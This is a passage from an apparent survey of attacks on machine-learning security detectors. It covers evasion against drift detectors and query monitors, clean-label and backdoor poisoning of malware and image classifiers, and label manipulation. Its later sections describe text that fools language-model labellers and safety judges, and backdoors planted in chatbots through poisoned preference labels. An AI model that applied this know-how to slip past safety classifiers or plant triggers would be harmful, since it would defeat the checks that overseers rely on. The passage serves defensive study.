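Because malware changes, some systems pair the classifier with a drift detector, a second model that flags files unlike the training data so that an analyst can inspect them. Yang, Lie and Papernot tested evasion against such pairs. Suppose u(x) measures how unfamiliar a file looks, and the analyst inspects the k most unfamiliar files. The attacker then needs both f(x′) = 0 and a u(x′) low enough to stay out of the top k.

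The attacker knew a tenth of the training files, used them to build substitute models, and sent no queries. The attacker then calculated one set of feature changes and applied it to every malicious file. This worked well against the classifier alone. On the Windows data, between 78% and 79% of malicious files evaded detection under the tightest limit on the size of the change, and up to 100% did under looser limits.

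An attacker facing only a classifier can change the malware more than necessary without lowering the success rate. When a drift detector called CADE was added, changes beyond a certain size lowered the overall success rate. CADE compares a file with the average harmless file and the average malicious file, and it flagged heavily changed malware as unfamiliar because its feature values were unlike anything in the training data. Small changes also failed, because the classifier still labelled the malware malicious. The attacker therefore needs a change large enough to cross the classifier's boundary but small enough to look ordinary to CADE.

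Another drift detector, Transcendent, gave less protection against overshooting. It measures how far a file lies from the boundary between the classes, so a file pushed far onto the harmless side looks clearly harmless, however odd it is. The substitute that worked best against Transcendent was different from the one that worked best against CADE, so an attacker who doesn't know which drift detector the operator uses may prepare for the wrong one.

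The drift detector also makes queries less useful, since a "harmless" verdict from f no longer means that the file will pass inspection. But this protection depends on human labour. In most of the experiments the analyst inspected 500 files a month, or 8% of the 6,212 in a month of the Windows data, and Yang, Lie and Papernot assumed that the analyst recognised every malicious one. VirusTotal receives a million new files a day, so inspecting the same share would mean 80,000 inspections daily.

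### Defences against queries and altered inputs

Hiding scores is easy and removes the attacker's best guide, but the results for verdict-only attacks show that it doesn't stop evasion. A stricter option is to limit or monitor queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that a flagged query is worse for the attacker than one that passes, since it can lead to throttling or a suspended account. Their redesigned attacks made between 1.5 and 7.3 times fewer flagged queries, though some needed many more queries overall. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even the few hundred flagged queries that remained would alert a defender.

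The Android attacker in *REPLICANT* used far fewer queries. The attack stops at its first success, so nearly every query before that is flagged, about six to seven per app. A limit strict enough to prevent this would also obstruct honest users.

Monitors look for runs of similar queries instead of counting queries. *MalProtect* (2023), a monitor built for malware detectors, detected attacks that made random changes after two to seven queries. It kept evasion to about 18% at most, while earlier monitors usually let through 60% or more. *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (2023) considers a monitor that tracks each account separately trivial to break, because attackers can spread their queries over many accounts. Pooling queries from all accounts helps, but similar queries are not always hostile. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels'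 Temporality* (2026) gives the example of successive stills from a security camera. A developer who scans every new build of a program would also send similar queries. None of this monitoring works if the detector runs on the attacker's own machine.

In adversarial training, the operator generates evasive inputs, adds them to S with their correct labels and retrains the detector. McFadden and colleagues repeated this for 15 rounds, then tested the hardened detectors against attackers with full access. Their own attack succeeded 9.9% of the time, and an older attack that they had not used in training succeeded 16.3% of the time. Adversarial training also made the detectors less accurate on ordinary apps, lowering the F₁ score, which combines the share of malware caught with the share of alerts that are correct, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month of testing.

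The protection was also narrow. In another experiment, they hardened the detectors using only half of the available code fragments. When the attacker had all of them, the success rate climbed back to 91.3%. Li and colleagues similarly found that training against altered programs cut the success of that attack from 13% to 5.1% but left the detector fully exposed to direct changes in feature values. Training against direct changes gave no protection against altered programs.

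### What the position does not allow

As the toy detector showed, inference access helps only with inputs that the attacker can edit. Yang, Wang and colleagues caused false alarms in nine of the 11 antivirus products, but only by inserting material into harmless programs. To discredit a rival's program this way, an attacker would have to get people to install a tampered copy.

Most attackers also have to alter each input, and usually test it, but they can reuse some of their work. The attacker in the drift-detector study made the same set of changes to every file, and the Android attacker reused a learned strategy.

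Retraining can also erode the attacker's progress, but ordinary retraining does so slowly. After seven months of updates, the altered malware from *Breaking the Black Box* evaded the seven products still under test only about seven percentage points less often. McFadden and colleagues retrained Android detectors every month on 400 newly labelled apps. Over three years, this lowered the average success rate of a fixed attacker who saw only the detector's verdicts from 93.9% to 88.5%. When they started from hardened detectors and added fresh evasive examples each month, the average success rate was 0.8%. Retraining therefore works mainly when the operator has evasive files correctly labelled as malicious to train on.

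### Why an attacker might stop here

An attacker may prefer evasion to poisoning because it is faster and requires no access to the operator's data. A poisoner has to get examples or labels into S, wait for the operator to retrain and hope that the effect survives, while an evader learns within seconds whether an attempt worked. Training a substitute model does require data, but the attacker can use public collections such as EMBER2024, which supply millions of labelled examples.

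Real attackers may not need a substitute model. Vassilev and colleagues describe a commercial detector of phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. Researchers found 100 samples that attackers had disguised among 4,600 that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images, without any optimisation.

A malware author who needs one program to run this week has little reason to poison the training data. Poisoning is worth the wait when the attacker cannot edit the file they want misclassified, such as a competitor's app, or wants many files to pass the detector without altering each one.

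## Training influence without control of the labels

Operators have to collect training data from outsiders, so attackers can influence training even when the labelling is sound. *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* (Severi, Meyer and colleagues, 2020) describes how this can happen to a malware detector. A security company needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled files. Harmless software is especially hard to cover because it includes custom programs, many versions of popular ones and the output of different compilers. Companies therefore use threat feeds such as VirusTotal, to which anyone can submit files. An attacker who submits a harmless program should expect it to be labelled harmless, so the attack has to work with that label.

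An outsider can sometimes change training examples without adding any. Suciu and colleagues studied a system that uses public vulnerability databases and Twitter to predict which software vulnerabilities criminals will exploit. An attacker can't create entries in the databases, but can post tweets about vulnerabilities already listed there, which changes features such as word counts. The label records whether an exploit exists, so it stays correct whatever anyone tweets. They also studied a system that predicts data breaches at organisations, partly from blacklists of misbehaving internet addresses. An attacker can change an organisation's features in this system by launching spam or attacks that seem to come from that organisation.

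### One optimisation inside another

Let P be the set of examples that the attacker adds to the training set S. The attacker wants to solve

maximise success(A(S ∪ P)) subject to |P| ≤ m and y = c(x) for every (x, y) in P,

where "success" measures how often the new detector makes the errors the attacker wants, and m is the number of examples the attacker can afford to add. The second condition is what makes the attack clean-label.

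The training procedure A itself solves an optimisation problem, which is roughly to find the detector f that minimises the total error Σ loss(f(x), y) over the examples in S ∪ P. To evaluate a candidate P, the attacker has to train a detector on S ∪ P, and has to do so again each time P changes.

In the toy detector, the attacker added two harmless files that scored 8 to get a program scoring 6 past the cut-off. One such file would have moved the cut-off only from 5 to 5.75. A single file would have been enough only if it scored above 10, higher than any of the malicious files. A file scoring that high would look odd to anyone checking the data, and the labeller might well call it malicious. So the attacker can add a few extreme examples or a larger number of ordinary-looking ones.

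One line of algebra gives the answer here because A only computes averages. Neural networks and large sets of decision trees have no such formula, so attackers use trial and error or approximations.

Attackers also have to guess at details of the problem, such as the size of S. If S held 300 harmless files instead of three, with the same average, the attacker would need 151 files scoring 8 rather than two. An attacker who doesn't know S, A or the feature extractor φ can solve the problem for a substitute detector, as in a transfer attack, and hope that the same examples work on the real one.

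An attacker needs fewer examples against a real detector than against the toy detector. Real detectors use many features, and a few examples can have a large effect in a region where the training data is sparse.

### Placing examples near a target

StingRay, an attack by Suciu and colleagues (2018), is designed to get one chosen input, the target, misclassified. The attacker starts with examples that resemble the target but already have the label the attacker wants. The attacker then gives each example a few more of the target's features, but not enough to change its true class. The attacker adds these examples to a substitute model's training data and retrains the model until it misclassifies the target or the budget runs out. The attacker also discards any example that noticeably harms the substitute's other classifications, since an operator might detect a general loss of accuracy.

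Suciu and colleagues tried this on the Android detector Drebin, which gives each feature a weight and adds up the weights of an app's features. Features found mostly in malware get weights that push the total towards "malicious". If enough harmless apps with the target's features enter the training set, retraining lowers those weights, and the target's total can fall below the cut-off.

One study ran 1,717 attacks, each meant to get one malicious app past the detector. The attacker knew the whole system and could add up to 425 apps, or 0.5% of the training set. Half the attacks succeeded, with an average of 77 added apps, or about 0.09% of the training set. The detector's F₁ score on other apps stayed at 99% of its earlier value. Most of the failed attacks had used all 425 apps, so some targets may lie too far from the decision boundary to reach within that limit.

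The attack depends on the labeller still marking the altered apps as harmless. To check this, the researchers built 19,632 such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. They excluded 7,785 whose originals VirusTotal had begun labelling malicious since the data set was made. Of the remaining 11,847, 89% kept a harmless label. The other 11% would have entered training as malware with the target's features, which works against the attacker.

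The table gives the results for attackers with less knowledge or control. In each case the attacker went ahead only when the substitute predicted success.

| What the attacker lacked | Success predicted by the substitute | Actual success |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| The operator's training method | 42% | 33% |
| 90% of the training set | 69% | 27% |
| The whole training set (8,514 similar apps instead) | 53% | 21% |
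| 40% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| 80% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Control of anything outside the app's manifest, which lists its permissions and components | 32% | 32% |

Hiding features protected the detector far more than hiding the algorithm did. It also misled the attacker. An attacker who knew only a fifth of the features expected 79% of the attacks to work, but only 3% did.

Secrecy helped much less with photographs. On a ten-class image classifier, an attacker who could see only the middle third of each picture succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 70% for one who saw everything. These attacks needed just 16 images on average, but that figure makes them look stronger than they are. The attacker added the images to small update batches for an already trained network, so they made up a much larger share of each batch than they would of a full training set.

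The tweet attack worked only 6% of the time, because most of what identifies a vulnerability comes from databases the attacker can't edit. The attack on the breach predictor succeeded 63% of the time in one scenario and 5% in another where the attacker controlled fewer features.

Reject On Negative Impact, the defence that discards training examples which cause extra errors, caught none of the poisoned apps in the 97 Drebin attacks on which the researchers could run it, because no single app did enough damage. They then built a version that measures each example's effect on the misclassified target, but it reversed only 15% of the attacks, even though it requires the operator to know which input the detector got wrong.

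### Tying a trigger to a class

StingRay gets one target misclassified for each set of added examples. A backdoor is more useful to an attacker who plans to release a lot of malware. The attacker puts the same pattern into many harmless programs and submits them, and they are correctly labelled harmless. If the pattern occurs in thousands of harmless training files and no malicious ones, the detector may learn to treat it as a sign that a file is harmless, since doing so causes no training errors. The attacker then adds the pattern to malware so that the detector will classify it as harmless.

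Severi and colleagues trace the idea of attacking without false labels to early research on worms, programs that spread from computer to computer. Some defences generated signatures automatically from captured worm traffic. In a "red herring" attack, the attacker included irrelevant features in the first worms, waited for the signature to depend on them, and left them out of later worms. The labels were correct because the captured samples were real worms.

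Correct labels make a backdoor harder to plant because a harmless program already has plenty of features that account for its label, so training may give the backdoor pattern little weight. Severi and colleagues therefore chose features that already strongly influenced the detector. They used SHAP, a method for explaining a model's decisions, which assigns each feature of a file a number for how far it pushed the decision towards "malicious" or "harmless". Adding up these numbers over many files shows which features matter most.

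They built two kinds of trigger from this. One set the most influential features to values that were rare or gave little evidence for either class, so that the other training data would do little to counteract the poisoned files. The other used combinations of values already found in real harmless files, which made the poisoned files harder to spot.

The main experiments used the first EMBER data set, a predecessor of EMBER2024, with 600,000 labelled training files and 2,351 features. The detector again used LightGBM. With 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, and a trigger of eight features, it caught less than 3% of the triggered malware, all of which an unpoisoned detector had caught. At a poisoning rate of 0.25%, it missed more than half. Its accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1 percentage points on average. A neural network was harder to poison and needed a larger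 trigger. At the 1% rate, it caught about 5% of triggered malware when the trigger had 32 features and under 1% when it had 128.

These figures come from editing the feature values directly. Severi and colleagues also wrote a tool to plant triggers in real Windows programs, but it could reliably control only 17 of the 2,351 features. In the runs they used to test defences, again at 1% poisoning, the LightGBM detector still caught 56% of triggered malware with the most effective trigger and 83% with the one designed to blend in. The attack was therefore much weaker, although they report that doubling the poisoning rate to 2% made up for most of the loss.

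They also ran altered programs in a sandbox, an isolated environment for observing what a program does. All the harmless programs that the tool could alter kept their harmless label, but only 61% to 66% of the altered malware samples still did their harm. The tool couldn't alter some files at all, so overall an attacker could use about 47% of existing malware. Someone writing new malware could do better by designing it around the trigger.

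This attack weakened surprisingly little when the attacker knew less about the model or the data. When the attacker was restricted to the 17 features and used a substitute model of a different type, the two detectors caught 55% and 57% of triggered malware. The attack was much weaker when it combined a substitute model, a fifth of the training data and the less conspicuous trigger, lowering detection by about 11 percentage points at 1% poisoning and 40 at 4%. All of these attackers knew which features the detector used. Severi and colleagues list this as a limitation, and StingRay's results suggest that it is a serious one.

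The attack also worked on other file types. With 1.5% of the training data poisoned, a PDF detector caught 21% of triggered malicious files on average, though results varied widely at lower poisoning rates. With 2% poisoned, Drebin caught 43%. *On the Robustness of Machine Learning Training in Security Sensitive Environments* (Severi, 2024) extended clean-label poisoning to classifiers of network traffic. The fields of a connection record depend on one another, so one version of the attack used a generative model to produce them.

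An operator can remove some of these backdoors. Severi and colleagues ran a standard outlier detector on only the 32 most important features. It removed all 6,000 poisoned files when the trigger had unusual values, but it also removed about 11,000 clean files. It found only 204 poisoned files when the trigger's values resembled those in clean files.

The 1% rate may be the greater obstacle. For a company that trains on 100 million files, 1% would be a million harmless programs, all carrying the same pattern. Nobody has shown in this setting whether an attacker needs the same share of a larger training set or only a similar number of files.

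### Twenty photographs

Most effective clean-label backdoors have relied on a substitute model or a long search, so researchers often describe them as computationally demanding. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Checkerboard*, avoided both for photographs. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, they added a faint pattern to 20 images (0.04% of the training set) and left the labels alone. The trained classifier then assigned 95.72% of test images from other classes to the attacker's class when they carried the pattern. An unpoisoned classifier made that mistake at most 5.2% of the time. Poisoning did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images. With only one poisoned image, the attack's success rate was 74.41%.

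The method avoids the inner optimisation problem. Instead of asking what a trained model will do, it asks which pattern stands out most from the normal variation in photographs. If δ is the pattern, α its strength and Σ the covariance matrix that describes how pixel values vary together, the measure of how much it stands out is

(α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

A change gets a high value if photographs hardly ever vary in that direction. The attacker doesn't know Σ, so Yang, Huang and colleagues replaced its inverse with the general assumption that neighbouring pixels tend to have similar brightness. With the pattern limited to brightness, the problem has an exact solution that requires no training images. The attacker needs access to images of the chosen class only to add the pattern to them.

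This measure doesn't guarantee that a network will learn the pattern, so alternatives of equal strength were tested. Random noise had a success rate of 0.64%. A brightness pattern calculated from all the training images reached 93.48%, slightly less than the pattern derived from the assumption alone.

Preparing Checkerboard's poisoned images took less than a tenth of a second, while most of the earlier attacks in the comparison took roughly 17 minutes to 28 hours. Checkerboard also requires less knowledge, which matters more because a day of computing won't stop a determined attacker. The attacker doesn't have to train a substitute model, and so doesn't need to guess the victim's architecture or obtain data like the victim's. The earlier attacks mostly had success rates below 11% on CIFAR-10, but they were limited to 20 poisoned images, the number Checkerboard uses, which is far fewer than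 many of them were designed for.

One low-effort attack is enough to refute the claim that correct labels necessarily make a backdoor difficult to create. The difficulty came from the way attackers searched for triggers. A single attack doesn't show how often they can skip that search, and results vary even among image classifiers. On a set of larger photographs in 100 classes, the attacker had to poison 520 images to reach a success rate of 83.76%. That was 0.4% of the training set but 40% of the chosen class, and with 460 images the rate was only 59%. In a detector with two classes of equal size, 40% of the harmless class would be a fifth of all the training data. Two transformers, a newer kind of neural network, were also more resistant when trained from scratch on CIFAR-10, with success rates of 50% and 36% for 20 poisoned images.

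Defences built for other backdoors did badly. One designed for clean-label attacks found 5% of the poisoned images while flagging 74% of the clean ones. Strongly blurring the images worked much better and cut the attack's success rate to almost zero on CIFAR-10, but a coarser pattern in 100 images raised it again to between 51% and 71%.

### Text and software

Text has no obvious equivalent of the smoothness of photographs, and an attacker can't change a word slightly. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) kept existing triggers and looked for better examples to put them in. They tested four kinds of trigger, including inserted words and a change of writing style, on four models and three data sets, one of them for detecting hate speech.

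The best method tested trains a substitute model and poisons the texts to which that model assigns the lowest probability of belonging to their true class. The existing words in such a text are weak evidence for its label, so training is more likely to make the detector rely on the trigger. With 2% of the training data poisoned, the average success rate was 68%, compared with 42% when the texts were chosen at random.

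Some of that gain probably comes from failed training. In one of the runs with random texts, the classifier's accuracy on a two-class task was 49.9%, no better than guessing. In five others, all on hate speech, the attack never succeeded and accuracy was exactly 86.0%, which suggests that the model gave every text the same label. Without these six runs, the averages would be about 48% and 68%, a smaller but still substantial difference.

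This attacker needs to read the whole training set and train a substitute on it, so the study doesn't show that clean-label attacks on text can need as little as Checkerboard does. The attack's success also depends on the choice of substitute. For one trigger on film reviews, texts chosen with the transformer BERT gave a 90% success rate against another transformer, RoBERTa, while texts chosen with an older type of network gave 5%.

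Checkerboard is hard to apply to software because it changes every pixel slightly, and an attacker can't change every feature of a program that has to keep working. The order of the features is also arbitrary, so a file's size may sit next to a count of web addresses, and an assumption about neighbouring values doesn't help. An attacker could instead use a public collection such as EMBER2024 to estimate how features vary, but the attack would then need data again, and would still have to work with the few features the attacker can control.

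The learning algorithm may also matter. Yang, Huang and colleagues attacked only neural networks, which can add up faint evidence from thousands of pixels. A decision tree compares one feature at a time with a threshold, so a change that crosses no threshold doesn't affect its output. Severi and colleagues planted backdoors in tree-based detectors using correctly labelled samples, but their attacker had to know the features, and even the 0.25% poisoning rate on EMBER was about six times Checkerboard's rate on CIFAR-10.

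## Labelling influence and the ways outsiders gain it

An attacker can get a wrong label into the training set S directly or indirectly. An attacker with direct influence records a wrong label y′ ≠ c(x) for an input x. For example, an annotator enters "harmless" for a file they know to be malicious, or a spammer with a webmail account clicks "not spam" on their own advertisement. An attacker with indirect influence leaves the decision to an honest labeller L, but supplies an input x′ that L will misjudge, so that L(x′) ≠ c(x′).

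Indirect influence is evasion aimed at the labeller instead of the detector. The attacker can use the same methods, such as practising on a substitute or querying the labeller if it is public. Direct influence takes no technical skill, but it covers only the items the attacker gets to label.

An attacker can sometimes get much the same effect as flipping labels without compromising the labeller. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) describes an attacker who rewords texts until a model misclassifies them, although a person would not. The attacker adds a trigger and puts the texts in the pool awaiting labels. The labeller classifies them correctly, but the labels conflict with what the model predicts from the wording, so it learns to rely on the trigger much as it would if someone had flipped the labels. Because every label is correct,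 this is training influence, even though its effect on the detector resembles that of a label attack.

### Paid annotators

Anyone a labelling company hires can directly influence the labels of the items they receive, as can anyone who bribes a worker or takes over a worker's account.

There is little evidence of annotators deliberately mislabelling data. *Man vs. Machine* (2014) studies crowdsourcing sites used for malicious campaigns, and how attackers can pollute the training data of detectors meant to catch the workers. It shows that people can be hired online for dishonest work, but the workers it studied were the detectors' targets and did not label the data.

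The usual protection is to have several people label each item and take the majority. Suppose a share p of the annotators is dishonest, the operator assigns three annotators to each item at random, and honest annotators never make mistakes. The label is wrong only if at least two of the three are dishonest, which happens with probability

3p² − 2p³.

Suppose three annotators label each item and the majority label is used. If 5% of annotators are dishonest, they can corrupt 0.7% of the labels, compared with 5% if each item had one annotator. If 20% are dishonest, they can corrupt 10.4%, so voting helps much less once an attacker controls a sizeable part of the workforce. Using three annotators per item also triples the cost of labelling.

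Voting protects difficult items less well, because honest annotators get some of them wrong. If each honest annotator has a 20% chance of misjudging an item, three of them will produce a wrong majority 10.4% of the time. If one of the three is dishonest, a mistake by either of the other two is enough, and the chance rises to 36%. An attacker with one account is therefore more likely to succeed by lying about borderline items, where a wrong answer also looks like an ordinary mistake.

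These figures apply when the operator assigns items at random and each account belongs to a different person. If workers can choose their own tasks, one person with several accounts may be able to cast all three votes on an item.

### User feedback

Huang and colleagues set aside the threat of spammers who open webmail accounts and mislabel messages. But Bursztein (2018) writes in *Attacks against machine learning* that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as "not spam" to mislead Gmail's filter. Google saw at least four large-scale attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

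This is the clearest evidence that attackers use direct labelling influence outside the laboratory. Bursztein does not say how many false reports there were or how they affected the filter, so it is unclear whether any attempt succeeded.

A user can correct the filter only on messages that reach their own account, but spammers can easily send mail to themselves. The service can limit how many reports it accepts from each account. If it accepts at most ten, an attacker who wants 10,000 wrong labels needs 1,000 accounts. The attack then costs as much as the accounts do, and Bursztein notes that limits on accounts and internet addresses have helped create a black market in both. He also warns operators against giving too much weight to reported errors, even though a report that the filter got something wrong seems more informative than one that confirms its verdict.

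Attackers can also use false reports to defame others. On a platform with public content, people can usually report posts, apps or videos they didn't make, so an attacker can label a stranger's content as abusive. Bursztein calls this "feedback weaponization" and lists taking down competitors, revenge and covering one's tracks among the motives. His examples include a black-market post about using Google to take down a competitor, and users of the forum 4chan who left thousands of one-star ratings in 2017 to lower the ranking of CNN's app.

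The ratings campaign against CNN's app is weak evidence of poisoning, because star ratings can lower an app's ranking without any detector learning from them. If a platform automatically hides posts that receive enough complaints, an attacker can get a post hidden immediately by filing them. If the platform also stores those complaints as training labels, the next detector may learn to flag similar posts by people whom nobody reported. Bursztein advises against penalising anyone on feedback alone, which helps limit the immediate damage, but preventing the later damage requires keeping unverified complaints out of the training set S or giving them little weight.

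### Labels that the detector guesses

In semi-supervised learning, the operator pays for a small set of labelled examples and collects a much larger set without labels. The partly trained detector predicts labels for the unlabelled examples, and training continues on these predictions, called pseudo-labels. *Poisoning the Unlabeled Dataset of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Carlini, 2021) reports that the best such models come within a few percentage points of ordinary training while using a hundredth of the labelled data. Because the detector labels its own training data, anyone who can add to the unlabelled set can try to make it assign wrong labels.

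For example, in a variant of the toy detector, A gives each unlabelled file the label of its nearest labelled neighbour, starting with the closest pair, and the finished detector classifies new files the same way. The harmless files again score 1, 2 and 3 and the harmful ones 7, 8 and 9, so the attacker's program, which scores 6, counts as harmful. The attacker then uploads three malicious files that score 3.8, 4.6 and 5.4. A labels the first "harmless" because it is closest to the file at 3, the second because it is closest to the first, and the third because it is closest to the second. The program at 6 is now closest to the file at 5.4, so the detector lets it through.

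The attacker never assigned or changed a label, but the attack would fail without the three files or if they were labelled correctly. It therefore needs both training influence and labelling influence, and the attacker gains both through the same upload.

Carlini needed to control only 0.1% of the unlabelled data, and says that clean-label attacks with the same goal required 1% of a labelled data set. If each data set held 50,000 examples, that would be 50 examples compared with 500. This suggests that misleading the labeller requires control of less data than working with correct labels, but the 1% figure reflects the attacks known in 2021. Checkerboard, the photograph backdoor described earlier, has since succeeded using correctly labelled examples that made up 0.04% of the training set, although its goal was different.

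An operator cannot prevent this poisoning simply by reviewing the unlabelled pool, because a careful review would amount to labelling it. Carlini points out that unlabelled data is useful only if it gets less scrutiny than labelled data. Existing defences against poisoning were poorly suited to the problem, so Carlini developed two new ones that mitigate the attack.

### Language models as annotators

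Developers of detectors for chatbot messages increasingly have language models label their training data. Qwen (2025), the model team at the Chinese company Alibaba, built a detector called Qwen3Guard from more than 1.19 million examples. Several of the team's general-purpose models voted on labels for the unlabelled examples, and the team combined the votes using a small hand-labelled set as a reference. The resulting labels had an F₁ score above 0.9 on a hand-labelled validation set. *DT-Guard* (2026) used a single model, GLM-5.1, to annotate examples pooled from public data sets. About 812,000 of the 1.9 million examples remained after filtering and balancing.

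An outsider can indirectly influence a language model that labels data by writing something that ends up in that data. The model reads its instructions and the item as one stretch of text, so wording in the item can affect the verdict. The clearest example is *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a data set from a public contest in which people emailed hidden instructions to a language model that managed a mailbox. The organisers used a language model to sort the emails by how clearly they contained such instructions, so the labeller was reading text that people had written specifically to manipulate language models.

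Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant*, tested how easily an item's text can influence the label it receives. They studied search engines, where the label records how well a passage answers a query on a scale from 0 to 3. They generated passages of 100 random words, inserted the query, and asked nine models from 2023 and 2024 to label them. The correct label was always 0. With the simplest instructions, GPT-4 gave about 26% of these nonsense passages the top score, while GPT-4o, a newer model, was largely unaffected. Passages that told the model to label them relevant were less successful, and most of the larger models ignored that instruction when the rest of the text was nonsense.

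Agreement with human judges only partly predicted how easily a model could be fooled. The simplest instructions produced labels that agreed well with human ones, but made the models much easier to fool. A high score on a hand-labelled validation set, such as Qwen's, is therefore good evidence of how a model labels ordinary examples, but weaker evidence of how it labels examples written to deceive it.

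In *Style Over Substance*, Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026) found a similar weakness in models that judge whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. They added fixed text before or after an otherwise unchanged reply. With the most effective addition for each model, GPT-4o-mini changed 19.9% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts to "safe", and Meta's detector, Llama Guard 4, changed 12.3%. Another detector, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, never changed more than 1.2% of its correct verdicts, which is within its normal variation when it judges the same reply twice.

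When Zhou and colleagues took the majority of three verdicts from GPT-4o-mini, the share of changed verdicts fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%. The calculation for human annotators assumed that annotators make honest mistakes independently, but a model asked three times tends to repeat its mistake. Rewriting the instructions so that the model graded only the harmful content reduced the share to 1.7%.

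Using different models together offers better protection because they have different weaknesses. The addition that worked best on Llama Guard 4 changed only 1% of GPT-4o-mini's verdicts. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had three detectors label requests and replies about images, and combined their verdicts into a five-level scale. The safest level requires all three to agree that an item is safe, so an attacker who fools only one can move a harmful item no further than the disputed middle levels. Llama Guard 4 was one of the three, so its weakness matters for current training data as well as for tests.

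*GuardTrace-VL* (2025) also favours voting by different models, and reports that three general-purpose models produced reliable safety labels when compared with expert judgements. The comparison excluded items on which all three models disagreed, and it measured ordinary accuracy rather than resistance to an attacker.

Attackers have begun to include text aimed at the AI models that might analyse their malware or web content. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware containing such text, though the text failed against some models and the sample may have been only an experiment. Unit 42, the threat research group at Palo Alto Networks, has reported the first case it has observed of web content meant to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements. Both are attempts at evasion, but they would also give the attacker labelling influence if the operator kept the AI system's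 verdict as a training label.

The studies by Alaofi and colleagues and by Zhou and colleagues show that outsiders can corrupt this kind of labelling. Neither group trained a detector on the wrong labels, so the studies don't show how much damage would follow. In *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues (2026) survey work on language models as judges, which are used for tasks such as labelling data and checking annotations, and describe the security risks as largely unexplored.

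### Preference labels

Chatbots learn partly from preference labels. A person compares two answers to the same prompt and records which is better, and a reward model learns from many such comparisons to score new answers. Rando and Tramèr showed in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (2023) that a malicious annotator could use this process to plant a backdoor in the chatbot. The annotator put a trigger in some prompts and marked the harmful answer as better. This attack requires both training and labelling influence. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) notes that an annotator who cannot write prompts can still reverse the comparisons on chosen prompts.

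A detector can also do part of the annotator's job. Qwen used Qwen3Guard's verdicts as feedback for training a chatbot, and reports that the chatbot became substantially safer while remaining helpful overall. If an attacker had taught the detector to misjudge some kind of reply, this training could have rewarded the chatbot for producing such replies.

### Choosing what gets labelled

Analysts can label only a small part of what a detector receives. In active learning, the system sends a person only the examples whose labels are likely to improve it most. In *Adversarial Active Learning*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2014) argue that security needs active learning more than other fields do, because attackers keep trying to evade detection and detectors therefore constantly need new labels. They also identify problems that arise when existing selection methods are used against an attacker.

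One common method selects the examples about which the detector is least certain. If p₁(x) and p₂(x) are the probabilities that the detector assigns to the two likeliest classes of x, then

margin(x) = p₁(x) − p₂(x),

and the examples with the smallest margins go to the annotator. In a detector with two classes, these are the examples with probabilities near one half. The margin depends on x, so whoever creates x can influence whether a person ever looks at it.

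An attacker could waste the analyst's time by submitting harmless apps that the detector finds hard to classify. The Android detectors that McFadden and colleagues retrained received 400 newly labelled apps a month. At that rate, labelling 400 of the attacker's apps would take the analyst a whole month and leave no time for new malware, even though every label would be correct.

In *Double-Cross Attacks*, Sanchez Vicarte, Wang and Fletcher (2021) used selection to plant a backdoor in image classifiers. They designed a faint trigger that also made the classifier uncertain, and added it to ordinary images of the target class. The classifier therefore selected these images for labelling, annotators labelled them correctly, and retraining taught the classifier to associate the trigger with the target class. It then assigned more than 90% of images containing the trigger to that class, with no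 loss of accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the poisoned images numbered less than 0.1% of the real training examples.

Online workers also labelled 1,000 images, some with the trigger and some without, in a test run through an Amazon service. Every image with the trigger met the service's default selection criteria, and 98.1% of them received the label the attacker wanted. The workers labelled 99.1% of the clean images correctly, so the trigger hardly affected their judgement.

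The attack passes the correct-label test, so it needs training influence rather than labelling influence. It is harder to stop because it exploits how examples are selected. Sanchez Vicarte and colleagues point out that active learning selects unusual examples because they teach the detector something new, so discarding such examples before training would work against this. *Adversarial Learning* (2017) tests a different defence, mixing selection methods so that an attacker who has learned to exploit one cannot use it to fill the whole labelling budget.

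### One labeller, many detectors

Labels are often reused in later projects. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a data set for training chatbot safety detectors, takes its labels for individual replies from a majority vote of three language models. Its developers chose the models and their instructions by how closely the resulting labels matched those of WildGuard, an existing detector. *FlexGuard* (2026) then used Aegis2.0 and WildGuard's data to train another detector. A language model gave every example a risk score, and the developers adjusted the scores to agree with the original "safe" and "unsafe" labels. This adjustment corrects mistakes by the language model but preserves any mistake in the original labels.

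Qwen's general-purpose models labelled data for Qwen3Guard, which was one of the three labellers for SafeAtlas-VL. Malware detectors also depend on shared labellers, because many of them learn from the same antivirus engines.

An attacker who misleads a widely used labeller can affect detectors they don't know exist. Poisoned inputs also spread when developers copy a data set. But the copy contains only the errors already in the original, whereas a labeller with an exploitable weakness can make new errors in every data set it labels.

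A copied label may do less harm in a new data set, because that data set may be much larger, other labellers may outvote the mistake, or a detector with different features may learn something else from the same example. The eight judges that Zhou and colleagues tested evidently did not all make the same mistakes, since they all agreed on only 55.5% of the unaltered replies. However, one of the eight only matched keywords, which exaggerates the disagreement. The two most similar models agreed on 94.2% of the replies.

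### Would trusted staff solve the problem?

An operator could remove most opportunities for direct influence by employing trusted people to label everything. No outside annotator, user or model could then set a label, so an attacker would have to corrupt an employee.

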